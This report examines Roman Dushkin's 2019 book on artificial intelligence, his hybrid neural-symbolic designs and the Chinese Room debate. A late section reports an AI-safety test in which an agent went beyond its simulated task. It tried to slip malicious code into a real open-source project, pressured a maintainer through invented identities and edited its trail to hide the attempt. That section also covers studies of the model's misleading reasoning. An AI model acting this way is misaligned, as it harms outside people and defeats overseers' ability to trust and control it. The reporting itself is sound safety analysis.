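# Roman Dushkin's book "Artificial Intelligence" and its picture of AI's future

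## The book, its author and its readers

*Artificial Intelligence* (in Russian, *Искусственный интеллект*) is a book by Roman Dushkin, a Moscow developer of AI systems who also teaches the subject and comments on it in the Russian press. DMK Press published the 280-page book in Moscow in 2019. These details come from Dushkin himself. *Структура ассоциативно-гетерархической памяти* ("Structure of associative heterarchical memory"), a 2022 paper by Dushkin, Lelekova and colleagues, lists the book with the ISBN 978-5-97060-787-9. The paper cites it at the start of its introduction as a general reference on the methods of artificial intelligence, so the book presumably surveys those methods.

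Web searches did not find the book's text, a chapter list, a publisher's description or a second edition. This report therefore relies on Dushkin's articles from 2018 to 2022 for his views around the time he wrote the book, and on his 2026 comments to the press for his later views. It is still unclear how the book presents the history of AI and how much space it gives to the dangers.

The book's intended readers also have to be inferred. DMK Press had already published the 652-page Russian edition of *Deep Learning*, the standard textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. By comparison, Dushkin's book covers the whole of AI in 280 pages, so it looks more like an introduction than a manual. That would fit Dushkin, whom his university describes as a writer of popular science and educational works.

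### From knowledge engineering to AI agents

Dushkin started out in knowledge engineering, which puts human experts' knowledge into a form that programs can use. In 1999 he and G. V. Rybina published an article on the automated extraction, representation and processing of "knowledge with NE-factors" in a control-systems journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Knowledge with NE-factors is incomplete, imprecise or uncertain, and the term comes from the negative prefix *ne* that begins the Russian words for these defects. For example, if a doctor says that a symptom "usually" points to a disease, a program that stores only true and false statements loses the "usually". Dushkin wrote a 115-page book on the same problem in 2011. Both works appear in the bibliography of *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems*, an article on where AI development should go next.

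By 2017 Dushkin was doing more practical work, according to the same bibliography. He, A. D. Zharkov and D. A. Ivanov contributed "From Safe to Smart City" to an IT forum in Nizhny Novgorod. The piece covers intelligent transport systems and systems for checking the weight and dimensions of vehicles. His journal articles from the years around the book range widely. Math-Net.Ru's *Dushkin, Roman V*, an entry in a Russian index of mathematical publications, lists a 2018 review of quantum technologies, followed by a paper on teaching software and two on the automation of buildings.

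The teaching paper appeared in the same year as the book and is the closest of the four to its subject. *Development of adaptive teaching methods using intelligent agents* proposes programs that work in online messengers as a teacher's assistants. They answer students' typical questions, and some very unusual ones, which relieves the teacher of much of the correspondence. Dushkin gave two affiliations in Moscow, a company called Deecrypto and the Artificial Intelligence Agency. By 2022 he was the agency's science and technology director, and all three of his co-authors on the memory paper also worked there.

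Around the same time he turned to more philosophical questions. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Roman V. Dushkin*, lists conference papers from 2021 and 2022 on general artificial cognitive agents. One is about how to recognise a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience.

In 2023 he joined MEPhI, a Moscow research university with roots in nuclear engineering, as a senior lecturer in cybernetics. His staff page, MEPhI's *Dushkin Roman V*, lists courses in functional programming, game theory and numerical methods, and student projects on designing cybernetic systems. It also shows how much his material has changed since the book. A 2026 paper compares groups of lightweight agents with a single large model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for academic work. The agents run on large language models, which are neural networks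 that learn from enormous amounts of text. ChatGPT, which made such models famous, came out three years after *Artificial Intelligence*.

Russian media gave him a grander title in 2026. In *Разработчик ИИ-систем*, a news item for the state broadcaster's site Vesti, Petrov (2026) introduced him as a developer of AI systems and a professor at the International Research Institute for Control Problems. A report by the radio station Govorit Moskva on his remarks about fear of AI, *Эксперт связал страх перед ИИ с «магическим мышлением»* (2026), also mentioned the professorship and added that he was general director of the company "А – Я эксперт" ("A – Ya Expert").

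Despite the press attention, searches found no reviews or reader ratings of the book, and the only citation found is Dushkin's own, in the memory paper. Math-Net.Ru lists four of his journal articles, with only seven citations in total: four for the quantum review, two for a 2021 paper on building automation, one for the paper on teaching agents, and none for the other paper on buildings. These counts come from one index and cover only the articles, and a book for general readers can sell well without being cited by scholars. Still, nothing so far supports calling *Artificial Intelligence* influential. The book is of interest because it records how a working Russian developer saw the field just before language models changed it.

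### What counts as artificial intelligence

In the glossary of their 2022 paper, Dushkin and colleagues define AI as a set of technologies that imitates human cognitive functions, including learning by itself, finding solutions without an algorithm fixed in advance, and reaching insights. Its results on specific practical data-processing tasks must be at least comparable with those of human intellectual work. The wording closely follows the definition in Russia's national AI strategy of October 2019, so it is better evidence of Russian usage than of Dushkin's own thinking. Under this definition, a system qualifies by what it can do, whether or not it thinks.

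The terms used to discuss that question are easily misunderstood. The American philosopher John Searle popularized "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program would really have a mind and understand things as a person does. He rejected strong AI and devised the Chinese Room thought experiment to argue against it.

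Engineers took over both terms and changed their meanings. They use "weak AI" for a system built for particular tasks, such as recognising number plates or recommending films, and "strong AI" for a system with general, human-level intelligence, which many now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). An engineer would call a machine strong AI if it could do every intellectual job that a person can do, but Searle could accept all its achievements and still deny that it understood anything.

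Dushkin uses "strong AI" in the engineers' sense. *On J. Searle's "Chinese Room" from the Hybrid Model of the Artificial* (Dushkin, 2020), an article in a Siberian philosophy journal, refers to "Strong Artificial Intelligence (or AGI)" as a theme of renewed scientific interest. The wording is awkward because the article is a critique of Searle, who used the same phrase for a different claim.

Dushkin's other favourite term is the cognitive agent, which is anything, living or artificial, that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts. The 2020 article describes such agents as "of arbitrary nature". For the artificial case, Dushkin and colleagues describe a complete machine whose control system continuously receives information from sensors and acts on the environment through actuators (motors or other devices that produce an effect). The definition is so broad that, taken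 literally, it comes close to including a thermostat, and it doesn't specify how much processing an agent must do between sensing and acting to count as cognitive.

In recent explanations for the general public, he includes more in that middle step. According to RT's *Профессор Душкин* (2026), he told the news site Gazeta.Ru in June 2026 that an agent differs from a chatbot in its independence. Given a task, it works out a sequence of actions, carries them out, analyses the feedback and corrects its plan. He added that 55% of requests to such systems in 2025 concerned personal matters and 30% concerned work. The agents he had in mind for his students in 2019 answered questions in a messenger. The older paper called them agents, but they were closer to what he now calls chatbots.

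### Two traditions and two winters

Dushkin and colleagues divide the methods of AI into two paradigms, top-down and bottom-up, citing a review article that Dushkin published in 2018, a year before the book. The top-down paradigm is symbolic AI. A programmer or an expert writes explicit facts and rules in a form that people can read, and the program applies the rules to the facts to derive new conclusions.

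The 2022 paper contains a small example of such a written fact, based on a template for the verb "create" with seven slots. The slots come from a list of nine roles that a word can play in a sentence, including the doer, the object, the place, the time, the tool and the material. To record that a carpenter made a table out of oak, the program fills the slots for doer, object and material and leaves the others empty. Anyone can open the record and read the stored fact, so if the table was really pine, a person can find the mistake and correct it.

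Neural AI, the bottom-up tradition, starts from examples. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "table". At first the weights are random, and so are the answers. A training procedure compares each answer with the correct one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many examples. No one writes a definition of a table for the network. What it learns about tables is spread through its weights, where a person cannot read it directly.

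Dushkin and colleagues say that bottom-up methods produce a "black box". With large amounts of data, they write, developers can raise its accuracy to the level they need, but its decisions are hard or practically impossible to interpret in human terms. Top-down methods produce a "white box", which is laborious to build and hard to keep up to date when the structure of the subject changes. Both descriptions are slightly oversimplified. More data does not bring a neural network to any desired accuracy on every task, and a white box is easy to read one rule at a time but much harder to read once thousands of rules interact. The comparison is still a fair description of why engineers chose one approach or the other before language models. The complaint about labour also draws partly on Dushkin's own experience, since he had worked in 1999 on getting knowledge out of experts and into programs.

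Both traditions go back to the 1950s, and both have had bad decades. AI researchers call these periods winters, when funding and interest fall because results have not met expectations. The first came in the 1970s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that the simplest neural networks could not learn some elementary distinctions, and research on them shrank. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a scathing review of AI to the British research council that paid for much of it, and British support for the field collapsed. The American military's research agency cut its spending on AI around the same time.

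Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, symbolic programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules and applied it to jobs such as diagnosing infections or configuring computer orders. Some saved their owners a lot of money. But companies found them expensive to maintain, because the rules had to change whenever the business did, and the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. The second AI winter lasted into the 1990s. Dushkin's first article on knowledge engineering came out after commercial interest in the subject had faded.

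Neural networks drove the revival that followed. In the 1980s researchers had worked out how to train networks with several layers, which avoid the limits that Minsky and Papert had found. From 2012 such networks, with faster processors and far more data, won one image-recognition contest after another. By the time *Artificial Intelligence* appeared, newspapers mostly used "AI" to mean deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

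Some people in the field expected the cycle to repeat. *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems* starts from *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, an essay by the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in early 2018. The article's abstract describes the essay's tone as pessimistic and highlights its warnings about what another round of hype might lead to. The article's bibliography includes a 2017 Russian news report in which the consultancy Gartner called the hype around AI harmful to both the technology and its customers. The article proposes that AI development move towards hybrid systems, which combine neural and symbolic parts, and Dushkin also favours this design.

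## Why Dushkin expects AI to combine neural networks with rules

It is unknown how *Artificial Intelligence* describes the direction of the field, but Dushkin had made a prediction a year earlier in his article *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems*, written for the journal *Economic Strategies*. The journal's website lists it among his articles, and the contents page of the issue, *For the High Norm* (2018), confirms the date.

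Dushkin started from Gary Marcus's critique of neural networks. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus credited them with considerable progress in recognising speech and images and in playing games. But he also raised ten concerns and concluded that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence.

### Marcus's ten concerns

Some of the concerns are about learning. A network typically needs thousands or millions of examples, while a person can learn a new idea from one sentence. Marcus made up the word "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and anyone who reads that definition can say whether they have one. What a network learns also transfers badly to new situations. Marcus cites an experiment by Ken Kansky and colleagues in which a network that played the video game Breakout well did much worse after small changes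 to the game, such as a higher paddle. Dushkin's bibliography also lists this experiment.

Marcus also argued that networks had no natural way to represent nested structures, such as a clause inside a clause, and struggled to draw conclusions that a text leaves unstated. They could not distinguish causes from correlations. Engineers had no good way to give them facts that people already knew, such as the laws of physics, and a network trained on past data could go wrong when the world changed. Finally, he objected that networks were opaque, that nobody could fully trust their answers, and that a method that worked in one setting was not guaranteed to work in another.

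Dushkin's bibliography shows what he thought of adding to neural networks. It includes works on ontologies (organised collections of concepts and the relations between them), on expert systems that explain their conclusions, and on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. With fuzzy logic, a program can treat a ten-tonne lorry as "heavy" to degree 0.7 and apply a rule about heavy vehicles to that extent. Fuzzy logic suits the vague expert knowledge that Dushkin had studied since 1999. He was reviving an old idea, since two of the listed books, from 1995 and 2001, are called *Hybrid Intelligent Systems*.

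The reasoning is easier to follow in a later paper that he wrote with Vladimir Stepankov of MEPhI. Dushkin and Stepankov (2021), in *Semantic Supervised Training for General Artificial Cognitive Agents*, start from the contrast between readable rules and black-box networks, and propose that a general agent should use both. They saw no fundamental obstacle to making networks even more accurate at recognising things. They did doubt that recognition would ever amount to understanding: a bee recognises the flowers that hold nectar without knowing what it is doing or why. (They also name Marvin Minsky as the early champion of the bottom-up side, an odd choice given what his 1969 book with Papert did to neural networks.)

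The view is still common among people who design general agents. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) describes the strengths and weaknesses of the two approaches as opposite "in some sense", and reports a current assumption that human-level AI will combine them. Opposite weaknesses are a good reason to try combining the approaches, but they don't guarantee success. A badly joined system could keep the weaknesses of both, leaving people unable to interpret the network or keep the rules up to date.

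### A design from sensing to action

Dushkin and Stepankov's paper contains a design for a complete agent. Suppose that it controls a garden robot which comes across a slug. (The slug is theirs; the robot is added here to make the steps easier to follow.)

The robot's sensors pick up signals, and filters turn them into usable data. A Center of Integration of Sensory Signals merges the data from the camera, the microphone and any other sensors into a single description of the scene. The description goes to an Associative-Hierarchical Memory, where it activates every linked concept, such as snails, sorrel and damp soil. The memory uses two stores, one of general knowledge and one of the robot's own experience, and both grow as the robot works. A Decision-Making Center then lists possible reactions and selects the best. Finally, a Linguistic Processor puts the decision into a form that other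 agents can understand and sends it to the actuators, perhaps a loudspeaker.

In the hybrid version, neural networks merge the incoming signals and produce the language. The parts between these two steps are symbolic. The memory is a map of concepts and their connections, and an inference engine, a program that applies rules to facts, makes the decisions. The design has no separate part for explaining decisions, so presumably the inference engine would do it by listing the facts and rules behind each choice. But Dushkin and Stepankov leave open whether a simulation of emotion should help select the reaction. If it did, the list would leave out part of the reason.

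The paper uses a thought experiment to explain how the agent learns. A small boy finds a slimy brown lump on his grandmother's sorrel, and she tells him it is a slug. At first he only attaches the word to what he sees, much as an image-recognition network does. Then he asks more questions and learns that a slug is a kind of snail and won't bite. Once he knows that slugs are snails, he can guess much about them that he has never observed.

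The agent should learn in the same way. It compares each new concept with its memory, finds the missing connections and asks a teacher to supply them. It could get general knowledge ready-made from sources such as Cyc, a collection of common-sense facts that people have been writing by hand since 1984. If this worked, it would answer two of Marcus's concerns, because the agent would need fewer examples and could use what people already know. But the paper is purely theoretical. The whole method depends on the agent having some mechanism for finding gaps in its own knowledge, and the paper does not say how to build one.

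### A thousand vehicles

A simple numerical example helps show what the rules in such a system contribute. The example is hypothetical and does not describe a system Dushkin built, although he has written about automated checks on vehicles.

A city bans lorries from a road. A camera photographs 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are lorries and 800 are cars, and a neural network labels each one. The network has an error rate of 5%, so 50 labels are wrong. Suppose it labels 10 lorries as cars and 40 cars as lorries. A written rule then requires the police to stop every vehicle labelled "lorry".

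The police stop 230 vehicles, 190 lorries and 40 cars. Every stop has a clear explanation: the road is closed to lorries, and the system labelled this vehicle as a lorry. This lets a driver in a small hatchback point out the mistake on the spot. If the city decides to admit lorries at night, someone can change one line of the rule without retraining the network. But the rule doesn't correct any of the 50 wrong labels, so 40 car drivers are delayed needlessly and ten lorries get through. The explanation for letting those lorries pass is just as clear, but their drivers have no reason to dispute it.

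To catch the errors, the system needs information from another source. If the road had a weight sensor, for example, a second rule could flag any supposed lorry that weighs only a tonne. The correction would come from comparing two independent measurements, and the rule would be a convenient way to compare them.

*Hybrid AI models*, a paper on making neural networks easier to interpret, proposes a similar division of work, in which a network compresses the data and a readable model makes the final decision. Its explanations may be less useful than those in the driving example, because the compressed data may consist of numbers with no obvious meaning. A driver can dispute whether an object is a lorry, but a rule about such numbers would not tell the driver much.

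### The case for learning from more data with more computation

In March 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay with almost the opposite conclusion to Dushkin's article. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but then general methods that made better use of growing computer power overtook those programs. These methods were learning and search, in which a program tries out many possibilities. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

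Even if Sutton is right, hand-built structure may well help today. But people have to write it, and they don't get faster every year as computers do. DeepMind's programs for the board game Go fit the pattern. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and in 2017 it beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

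Supporters of hybrid systems also cite AlphaGo. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls it perhaps the simplest example of a hybrid, since a search explores possible moves within the rules of the game and neural networks estimate which of them are likely to win. AlphaGo Zero no longer needed human games to learn from, but it kept the symbolic parts, the rules and the search. Dushkin's design uses both human expertise and symbolic parts, and Sutton's argument counts only against the expertise.

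By the time Dushkin was developing his design, deep learning's own pioneers also saw gaps in it. *Hybrid AI systems are quietly solving the problems of deep learning*, a 2020 article on the technology news site The Next Web, reported that many of them had acknowledged at recent conferences that it lacked some fundamental components. But they did not necessarily support hybrids. Yoshua Bengio, for example, argued in a December 2019 talk that researchers should extend neural networks themselves to deliberate reasoning.

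Language models then became the best evidence for Sutton's side. Dushkin and Stepankov were impressed by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but they still considered context and common sense unsolved and were unsure whether an agent that received only text could learn by their method. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from text alone. Its successors keep track of context over long conversations and can use "schmister" correctly once given the definition, all without a hand-written store of common sense. They still train on far more language than a child ever hears, and they remain hard to interpret, so Marcus was partly right. But his doubts about nested sentences and unstated conclusions are now much less convincing, and no leading system gets its general knowledge from Cyc.

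Bennett doubts that scale is enough. He argues that the gains from larger models are diminishing, that these models use too much energy, and that they will always struggle with novelty, because novel situations by definition have few examples. The Bitter Lesson predicts that scale will eventually work, and Bennett replies that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He expects AI to combine methods, although he admits that hybrids are hard to build and can end up ad hoc for lack of a theory. His point about novelty now looks weak, since by late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had long left open.

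### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is a good place to compare the two views, because a program can check whether a proof is correct. A person or model first writes the theorem and its proof in an exact formal language. The checker accepts the proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If a line fails, the model gets an error message and tries again. Wrong attempts take time but never reach the finished proof. Unlike the rule in the vehicle example, which took every label as given, a proof checker tests every line. It can't check whether the formal theorem matches what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the statement carefully.

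*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

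Dushkin could fairly count this as a success for hybrid AI. In AlphaProof a language model wrote the formal proofs, and a symbolic program checked that they were correct. Without the checker, mathematicians would have had to read the proofs themselves or take them on trust, and trust was one of Marcus's ten concerns. A supporter of scale would reply that the ideas came from the model, which had learned by practising on a vast number of other problems. The checker contributed none, since it applies the same rules of logic to every theorem, much as the rules of Go are the same for every game. It also makes scale more useful, because developers can use more computation to make further attempts and train new models on the ones that pass.

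*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) argues that neural networks are themselves a kind of hybrid symbol system. By that definition, every successful neural network counts as a successful hybrid, and Dushkin's prediction could hardly fail. The prediction is only worth testing if it means that a separate symbolic part adds something that a larger network would not.

The next Olympiad, in 2025, provides some evidence on that. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language without a formal checker and scored 35, enough for gold. The result seems to favor scale, though both the problems and the underlying models differed from the previous year's. Human judges also had to mark the 2025 answers, which is practical for six school problems but would be much harder for a proof thousands of pages long.

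A better comparison would give the same model the same theorems and the same amount of computation, and change only the help it gets. In one version, the model would check its own proofs. In a second, it would use a formal checker, and in a third, it would also have a library of proof strategies written by experts, the kind of knowledge Dushkin began his career collecting. Mathematicians would count the correct proofs in each version, and the researchers would then repeat the test with ten and a hundred times the computation.

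If the unaided model caught up with the others as computation grew, Sutton's side could more fairly claim successes like AlphaProof's. If the checker kept its advantage, that would favour hybrids, but only general ones that take little effort to build. Dushkin's design also relies on written knowledge of the world, so to support it, the expert library would have to keep its advantage too. The researchers would need to be careful about training, because a model that has practised on thousands of checked proofs has already had help from a checker, even when it works alone.

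## Whether machines can understand, and whether to fear them

It is unknown what *Artificial Intelligence* says about strong AI, when it might arrive or what risks it might bring. The nearest evidence is Dushkin's article *On J. Searle's "Chinese Room" from the Hybrid Model* (2020), which the journal received in January 2020, soon after the book came out. In it, Dushkin argues that an artificial agent can understand language and, more broadly, the situation it is in. He is responding to John Searle, who had argued forty years earlier that no computer could understand anything just by running a program. The article's abstract mentions no dangers.

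### Searle's thought experiment

Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program with general facts about restaurants can work out that he didn't. Some AI researchers said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, tested this claim by imagining himself doing the computer's job.

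In the Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He does not know that the batches contain background facts, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols the rules tell him to send back are the answers. Eventually the people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story involves a hamburger. If they switch to English, he answers just as well, but now he understands the story and the questions.

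The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the logic in three steps. If strong AI in Searle's sense is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives anything running it an understanding of Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. He argued that a program works only on the form of symbols, and form alone doesn't supply meaning.

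Searle's conclusion is narrower than many people assume. He denied only that the right program is enough to make a machine think. He thought it obvious that machines can think, because human beings are machines, and he allowed that an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had reached a similar conclusion in 1961 in "The Game", a story he wrote under the pen name A. Dneprov. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The hero decides that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

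### The systems and robot replies

Many critics objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He also argued that, by the critics' reasoning, his stomach might count as understanding something, since it too processes information in some sense.

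Searle's argument may fail even if he memorises the rules. The philosopher David Cole suggested asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast, and the answers would not describe Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind that the running program has created, and we cannot infer anything about that mind from Searle's ignorance of Chinese. This seems the best reply to Searle, although it shows only that a second mind is possible.

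Other critics accepted that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but wanted to put it in a robot with a camera and arms. It could then learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing and handling one. The Russian philosopher Vadim Vasilyev has made a similar objection, which Sepetyi discusses in *Can the Chinese robot think?* Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of his incoming symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know that and is still matching shapes. He added that these critics give up part of the original claim, since they admit that handling symbols is not enough without contact with the world.

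### Does Dushkin's agent escape?

Dushkin first defines understanding at the intersection of neurophysiology, information theory and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback). He then presents an abstract architecture for a cognitive agent and claims that an agent with this architecture can understand in this sense. The abstract doesn't give the wording of the definition or the parts of the architecture. An English version, Dushkin and Stepankov's *Criticism of the «Chinese Room» by J. Searle*, followed in the proceedings of a 2021 conference.

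The garden robot from the previous section probably shows the kind of agent Dushkin meant, since it comes from a paper that he and Stepankov wrote at about the same time. Suppose Searle climbs into that robot. The camera sends him rows of numbers. He does the neural network's job by multiplying them by the weights in one ledger and adding up the results, which gives him a code, say 4071. A second ledger, the memory, links 4071 to 388 and 2215. Following a rule, he then sends out 96, and a loudspeaker that he can't hear announces a slug. He has now run both the neural and the symbolic parts of the hybrid without learning that there is a garden. The hybrid design may make a better robot, but it raises no new objection to Searle's argument, because a neural network is also a calculation that a patient person could do by hand.

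Searle had already considered a robot that combined all these advantages, with a computer that simulated every synapse of a human brain. He agreed that people would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind as long as they knew nothing about how it worked. But he thought they would have no reason to once they learned that a program explained its behaviour.

Searle's answers still apply to Dushkin's argument if "understand" means what Searle meant by it. Searle could accept that the agent fits Dushkin's definition and still insist that it understands nothing.

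That is less of a defeat than it sounds, because Searle never defined understanding either. He relied on clear cases: he understood stories in English, and his car and his adding machine understood nothing. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) finds the same gap in the major replies to him. His critics argue about who or what in the room understands without defining understanding, so Searle can always answer that it isn't the real thing, whereas a definition at least gives engineers something to test.

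But Dushkin's definition of understanding has to exclude the right things. Searle scorned the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that machines as simple as thermostats could be said to have beliefs, and he held that any theory with that result was false. Dushkin's broad definition of a cognitive agent nearly includes thermostats, so his definition of understanding must exclude them. He seems to have wanted a demanding definition, since he and Stepankov did not think that even a bee understood what it was doing.

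O. P. Kuznetsov, who heads a laboratory at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Control Problems, would require more than linked concepts. In the abstract of his talk *Проблема понимания и искусственный интеллект* ("The problem of understanding and artificial intelligence"), he describes understanding as interpretation through a person's picture of the world. People form that picture by acting in their environment, and meanings depend on biological and social goals. By that standard, a robot that knows a lot about slugs might still not fully understand them, because it has no reason of its own to care about the sorrel.

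### Dubrovsky's case for studying consciousness

David Dubrovsky of the Academy's Institute of Philosophy thinks AI developers have left out consciousness for too long. In *The task of creating an Artificial General Intelligence and the problem of consciousness*, Dubrovsky (2021) traces this habit to Alan Turing, whose method was to state a task and find operations that solve it, without asking whether the machine was conscious. Dubrovsky credits this method with opening the computer age and expects it to serve ordinary applications for a long time, but he thinks general AI needs something more. He also had a national motive, writing that Russia was well behind its main competitors and that it was pointless to chase them along the established routes.

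Dubrovsky calls consciousness "subjective reality", a term that covers every conscious state, from a sensation to a plan. Each state has two sides. A person who sees a tree is aware of the tree and also, at least faintly, aware that the experience is their own. In severe mental illness the second side can fail, and patients panic because their thoughts no longer seem to belong to them. Normally each side keeps correcting the other. Someone who slips on ice, for example, revises their opinion of both the pavement and their own balance. Dubrovsky points out that in robots, one part of the system deals with the surroundings while separate mechanisms check that the software and hardware are working. He thinks a robot that joined the two functions could widen its own range of skills.

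Unlike Searle, Dubrovsky accepts that the same information can have different physical carriers. He wants engineers to build working analogues of what consciousness does, and Dushkin's architecture could presumably include some of them.

Much of the paper is an argument with a 2021 Russian book on strong AI by Alexander Vedyakhin and colleagues. They pointed out that programs had become superhuman at narrow tasks without any of the special qualities of the human mind, and suggested that greater generality might not require those qualities either. Developments since then support this suggestion. Language models now handle an enormous range of tasks, and their developers achieved this with more data, computation and training, without first analysing subjective reality. Dubrovsky went further and wrote that an agent needs a solution to the "hard problem" of consciousness, the puzzle of how experience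 relates to physical processes, to tell physical causes from informational ones. That now looks very doubtful. His narrower suggestion, that robots should monitor themselves and their surroundings together, could still be good engineering.

### What Dushkin said in 2026

Dushkin's papers of 2020 and 2021 treated strong AI as something to design. His comments to the press in August and September 2026 are about work and worry, and don't mention strong AI. It is impossible to say whether these comments depart from the book.

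On 27 August he told Vesti that technological progress had sped up sharply and that changes could come within a few years, first in the automation of complex processes. He also said that robots will not replace people, which became the headline, but he was discussing where robots, especially humanoid ones, would be used first. He expected this to be in places that people cannot reach or can hardly bear, perhaps including Mars. He added that societies which master these "new means of production" will pull ahead in science, followed by innovation and then everything else.

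The two predictions fit together less well than he suggests. A society gains from a new means of production largely because it can do more with the same labour. If robots allow six people to do the work of ten, four jobs may be lost even though no robot has replaced a human being. Where robots are used first is a poor guide to where they will be used later. His remarks also leave out the software agents he had described in June, which can do office work without a body.

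The September headline is more misleading. On 23 September Govorit Moskva reported that Dushkin had linked fear of AI to "magical thinking". He was talking about employees of leading AI companies and research centres. The *Financial Times* had written that these employees were under growing psychological strain because they believed their work might seriously endanger society. Dushkin said that a worker whose head is full of "horror and nightmare" is engaged in a kind of magical thinking, and that even an engineering education does not protect against it. He also said that companies should give their staff psychological support, and that people who label training data can suffer from the illegal images they have to look at.

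That position is more sympathetic than the headline suggests, but it contains no argument that the employees are wrong. Dushkin came closest to one when he said that the media can whip up fear and that the state will do whatever national security requires. Neither point helps to decide whether an AI system might do something its operators never intended.

### Danger without a mind

One case for concern doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. In June, Dushkin described a kind of agent that keeps correcting its plan from feedback. Its operators give it a task but can't list every unacceptable way of doing it. When the intended way fails, the agent uses the feedback to look for another. A more capable agent finds more ways, including some that the operators would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

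The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026. As a security exercise, it had asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 instead tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

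AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. The agents had open internet access, and the filters that normally block dangerous hacking were off. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think the task had no solution within the rules. But that can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

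AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The rate for Mythos 5 needs some caution because its nine runs were not independent decisions to misbehave. An agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

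In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) examined how Mythos 5's failure to act as intended contributed to the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation to study the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

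The invalid justifications are a point in favour of Dushkin's readable rules. A language model's written reasoning may not show why it acted, whereas an inference engine can list the facts and rules it actually used. But a readable agent can still choose a bad plan. Its log might accurately record that the maintainer's approval would complete the task and that a second fake account would make approval more likely, and somebody would still have to read it in time to intervene.

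Such incidents also appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four were already known, and the search found nothing else as serious. In those cases the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Most of the transcripts presumably offered no opportunity for such access, so four in 481 million is not a measure of the risk.

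### Where the sides really disagree

*Hybrid Bionic Cognitive Architecture for Artificial General Intelligence Agents* (Dushkin and Stepankov, 2021) uses "strong AI" in the engineers' sense, which Searle's argument doesn't rule out, so Searle and Dushkin are partly arguing about different machines. They still disagree about whether the right organisation is enough for understanding in any physical material, as Dushkin thinks, or whether the material must also have the causal powers of a brain, as Searle thinks. Better test scores can't settle this, because the man in Searle's room already gives perfect answers without understanding them. Dubrovsky's claim that general AI needs a theory of consciousness is different, since engineers can refute it by building general AI without one.

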